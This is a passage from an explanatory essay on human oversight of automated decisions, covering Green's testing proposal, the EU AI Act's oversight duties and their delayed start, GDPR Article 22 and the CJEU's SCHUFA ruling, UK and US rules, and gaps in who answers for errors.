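In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

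This kind of testing could have prevented some of the worst failures. If Michigan's agency had investigated 100 of MiDAS's fraud findings by hand before sending any out, it would probably have found about 85 false accusations. Requiring public approval protects people less reliably, since a council can vote for a bad tool. The proposal also covers only government, so it would not have helped Pell.

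People who think human oversight can work can reasonably reply that staff at the Allegheny hotline overrode many of the algorithm's errors, as Green himself acknowledges. Those workers could read the original records, whereas participants in many of the discouraging experiments had no more information than the algorithm. Sterz, Langer, Gaube and their colleagues treat effective oversight as a problem of job design. On their view, if a loan officer misses errors because she sees only a score, the lender should give her a better screen and more time, and can then measure whether she catches more errors.

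The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Green accepts that research could improve oversight, but he wants agencies to assume that oversight doesn't work until they have tested it. That seems right for software that can help send people to jail or take away their income, because those people are harmed if oversight fails. Better job design also doesn't answer Green's other objection, that even a perfect supervisor could not fix a tool that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one used for oppressive surveillance.

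### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but it also requires developers to show that their systems meet other standards, such as accuracy. *Article 14*, in its current form, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness and many of those used in policing, courts and public benefits.

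Article 14 mainly binds the provider, usually the developer. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables supervisors to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act has no separate fine for an employee who misses an error.

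These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The duties will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

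The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. A provider that follows these standards can presume it complies with the law. Until they exist, developers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

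Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the law for explicitly requiring only the provider to address automation bias, when the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should cover automation bias too, though this isn't written in the law. Providers might also think a warning in the manual is enough, but Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because the law requires oversight to be effective.

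Enforcement would also be difficult, because a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records. If timestamps showed that Pell's officer confirmed each refusal in four seconds, an expert could reasonably conclude that the officer wasn't checking them.

The law has no comparable provision about supervisors who distrust a good system. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this may encourage developers to design systems that supervisors override too often, because developers are less likely to get into trouble for a wrong override.

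Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, a look-alike may fool both people. The rule in Article 26 would be more useful to someone like Angela Lipps, because it forbids police searching recorded images to take a decision that harms someone based solely on a match from this kind of software.

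The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside it, and so might many of banks' fixed if-then systems. Europeans have to rely on data protection law for systems the Act doesn't cover.

### When human approval doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists its three conditions: the decision must be about an individual, be based solely on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the refusal of an online credit application.

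People have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. Green objects that a right to human intervention helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and often only after the harm has occurred.

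Most organizations would rather have a person approve the decision, so that Article 22 doesn't apply. European data protection authorities have said that the person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture". According to Green, their guidance and the UK regulator's suggest that a decision should count as automated if the person agrees with the software too often.

How often a reviewer agrees with the algorithm is a poor test on its own. Because errors are rare, the lender's reviewer with the best threshold for equal harms would override only about 83 of 10,000 decisions, or 0.8%, and would seem to approve almost everything without checking. The reviewer who made 665 overrides doubled the number of wrong decisions, yet she would seem more independent. It would be better to check which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and how many planted errors she caught.

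In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for two companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to CJEU (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the weights and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case worried that, if that was right, nobody would owe OQ a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

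The CJEU ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

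A person's approval can therefore be legally irrelevant even if it isn't a token gesture. Suppose a bank's analyst has authority to approve anyone but refuses nearly everyone with a low bureau score. Under *SCHUFA*, the bureau made the automated decision when it produced the score, before the analyst opened the file. If the analyst often approves people with low scores, as might happen with a bank's yellow cases, the bureau has a good argument that producing the score was not an automated decision.

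Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organization could meet all of the AI Act's oversight requirements, warn its staff about automation bias and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. That reading is plausible, but *SCHUFA* involved a score from another company, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to someone like Pell, whose lender calculated the score itself. Her best argument would be that the officer's click was a token gesture.

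In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge such decisions, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Hamburg regulator's fine over unexplained credit card refusals enforced the same kind of duty to explain.

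CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that a credit scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm itself. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. A rule like this might have helped Glenn Rodríguez, who could not find out how much a wrong answer had raised his COMPAS score.

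The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Pell's case shows that such an explanation can be true and still fail to reveal the error.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organizations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

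These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so a British lender couldn't avoid them by having an officer click "confirm" without looking. The word "meaningful" is in the Act itself, whereas the EU relies on guidance and court rulings. But the Act doesn't fully define the word, and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after Britain left the EU.

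Once a decision counts as automated, an EU lender can make it only under one of the three exceptions, while a British lender can usually go ahead if it offers a review afterwards. In either place, a review is of little use to someone in Pell's position if it comes after the seller has found another buyer.

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, so a person's rights depend on the type of decision. In credit, a lender must give the main reasons for a refusal and name any bureau whose report it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute it, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. If Pell lived in the United States, she could probably get the car loan corrected this way. But the lender would not have to reconsider her application, and nobody would have to ask why its officer hadn't opened the bank statements.

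People who sue police or other officials for the harm usually bring a civil-rights suit, which can make an individual supervisor personally liable. Osorio, for example, sued the detective who arrested him. An officer can escape liability if the law was not clearly established at the time. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom, which can include a serious failure to train its officers, caused the violation. Judges are almost completely immune from damages for their rulings.

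Developers have been harder to sue. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected a mother's product-liability claim over the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool. Her son had been killed after a New Jersey court released the suspect. The appeals court held that the tool was not a "product" under New Jersey law. Another state's law might treat commercial software differently.

| Law | Developer | Organization using the software | Individual supervisor |
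|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Must make effective oversight possible and address automation bias | Must provide competent supervisors with training, authority and support | No separate fine for an employee's mistake |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Usually no duty, unless it also produces scores about people, as SCHUFA does | Needs an exception to automate, and must offer safeguards and explanations | Normally not liable |
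| UK Act of 2025 | Usually no duty | May generally automate, with safeguards | Normally not liable |
| US sector and civil-rights law | Varies by state and product; credit bureaus must investigate disputes | Lenders must give reasons; cities are liable for their policies and customs | Officials can be personally liable, but judges are mostly immune |

### Failures that no one has to answer for

Suppose Pell's officer had opened her statements, studied them for ten minutes and still overlooked the final car payment. A person would have made the decision, so neither Article 22 nor the British safeguards would apply, unless a court decided that an earlier score had in effect determined the outcome. One honest mistake wouldn't show that the lender had broken the AI Act, and ordinary carelessness by an American official doesn't usually violate the Constitution. The GDPR requires companies to keep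 personal data accurate, which might give Pell a claim over the outdated file, but she would have no claim over the failed check.

A wrong override is also hard to challenge. If the software correctly approves an applicant and the loan officer then refuses her on a hunch, the error comes from human judgment, which these laws mostly treat as the safeguard. She could sue if the officer discriminated against her, but she would need evidence, and she may never learn that the software had approved her.

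People harmed by a decision about someone else have even fewer rights. The San Francisco court assessed the risk of the man later accused of killing Ed French, so a right to contest the score would have belonged to that man rather than to French. If the judge erred by trusting a score that was too low, judicial immunity would protect her from a suit by French's family. Victims of military errors are also largely outside these laws, since the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

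Other victims, such as people whom the Dutch probation service scored wrongly, may have legal rights but can't prove that the error harmed them. The AI Act will require organizations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the probation service's formulas were wrong for about seven years.
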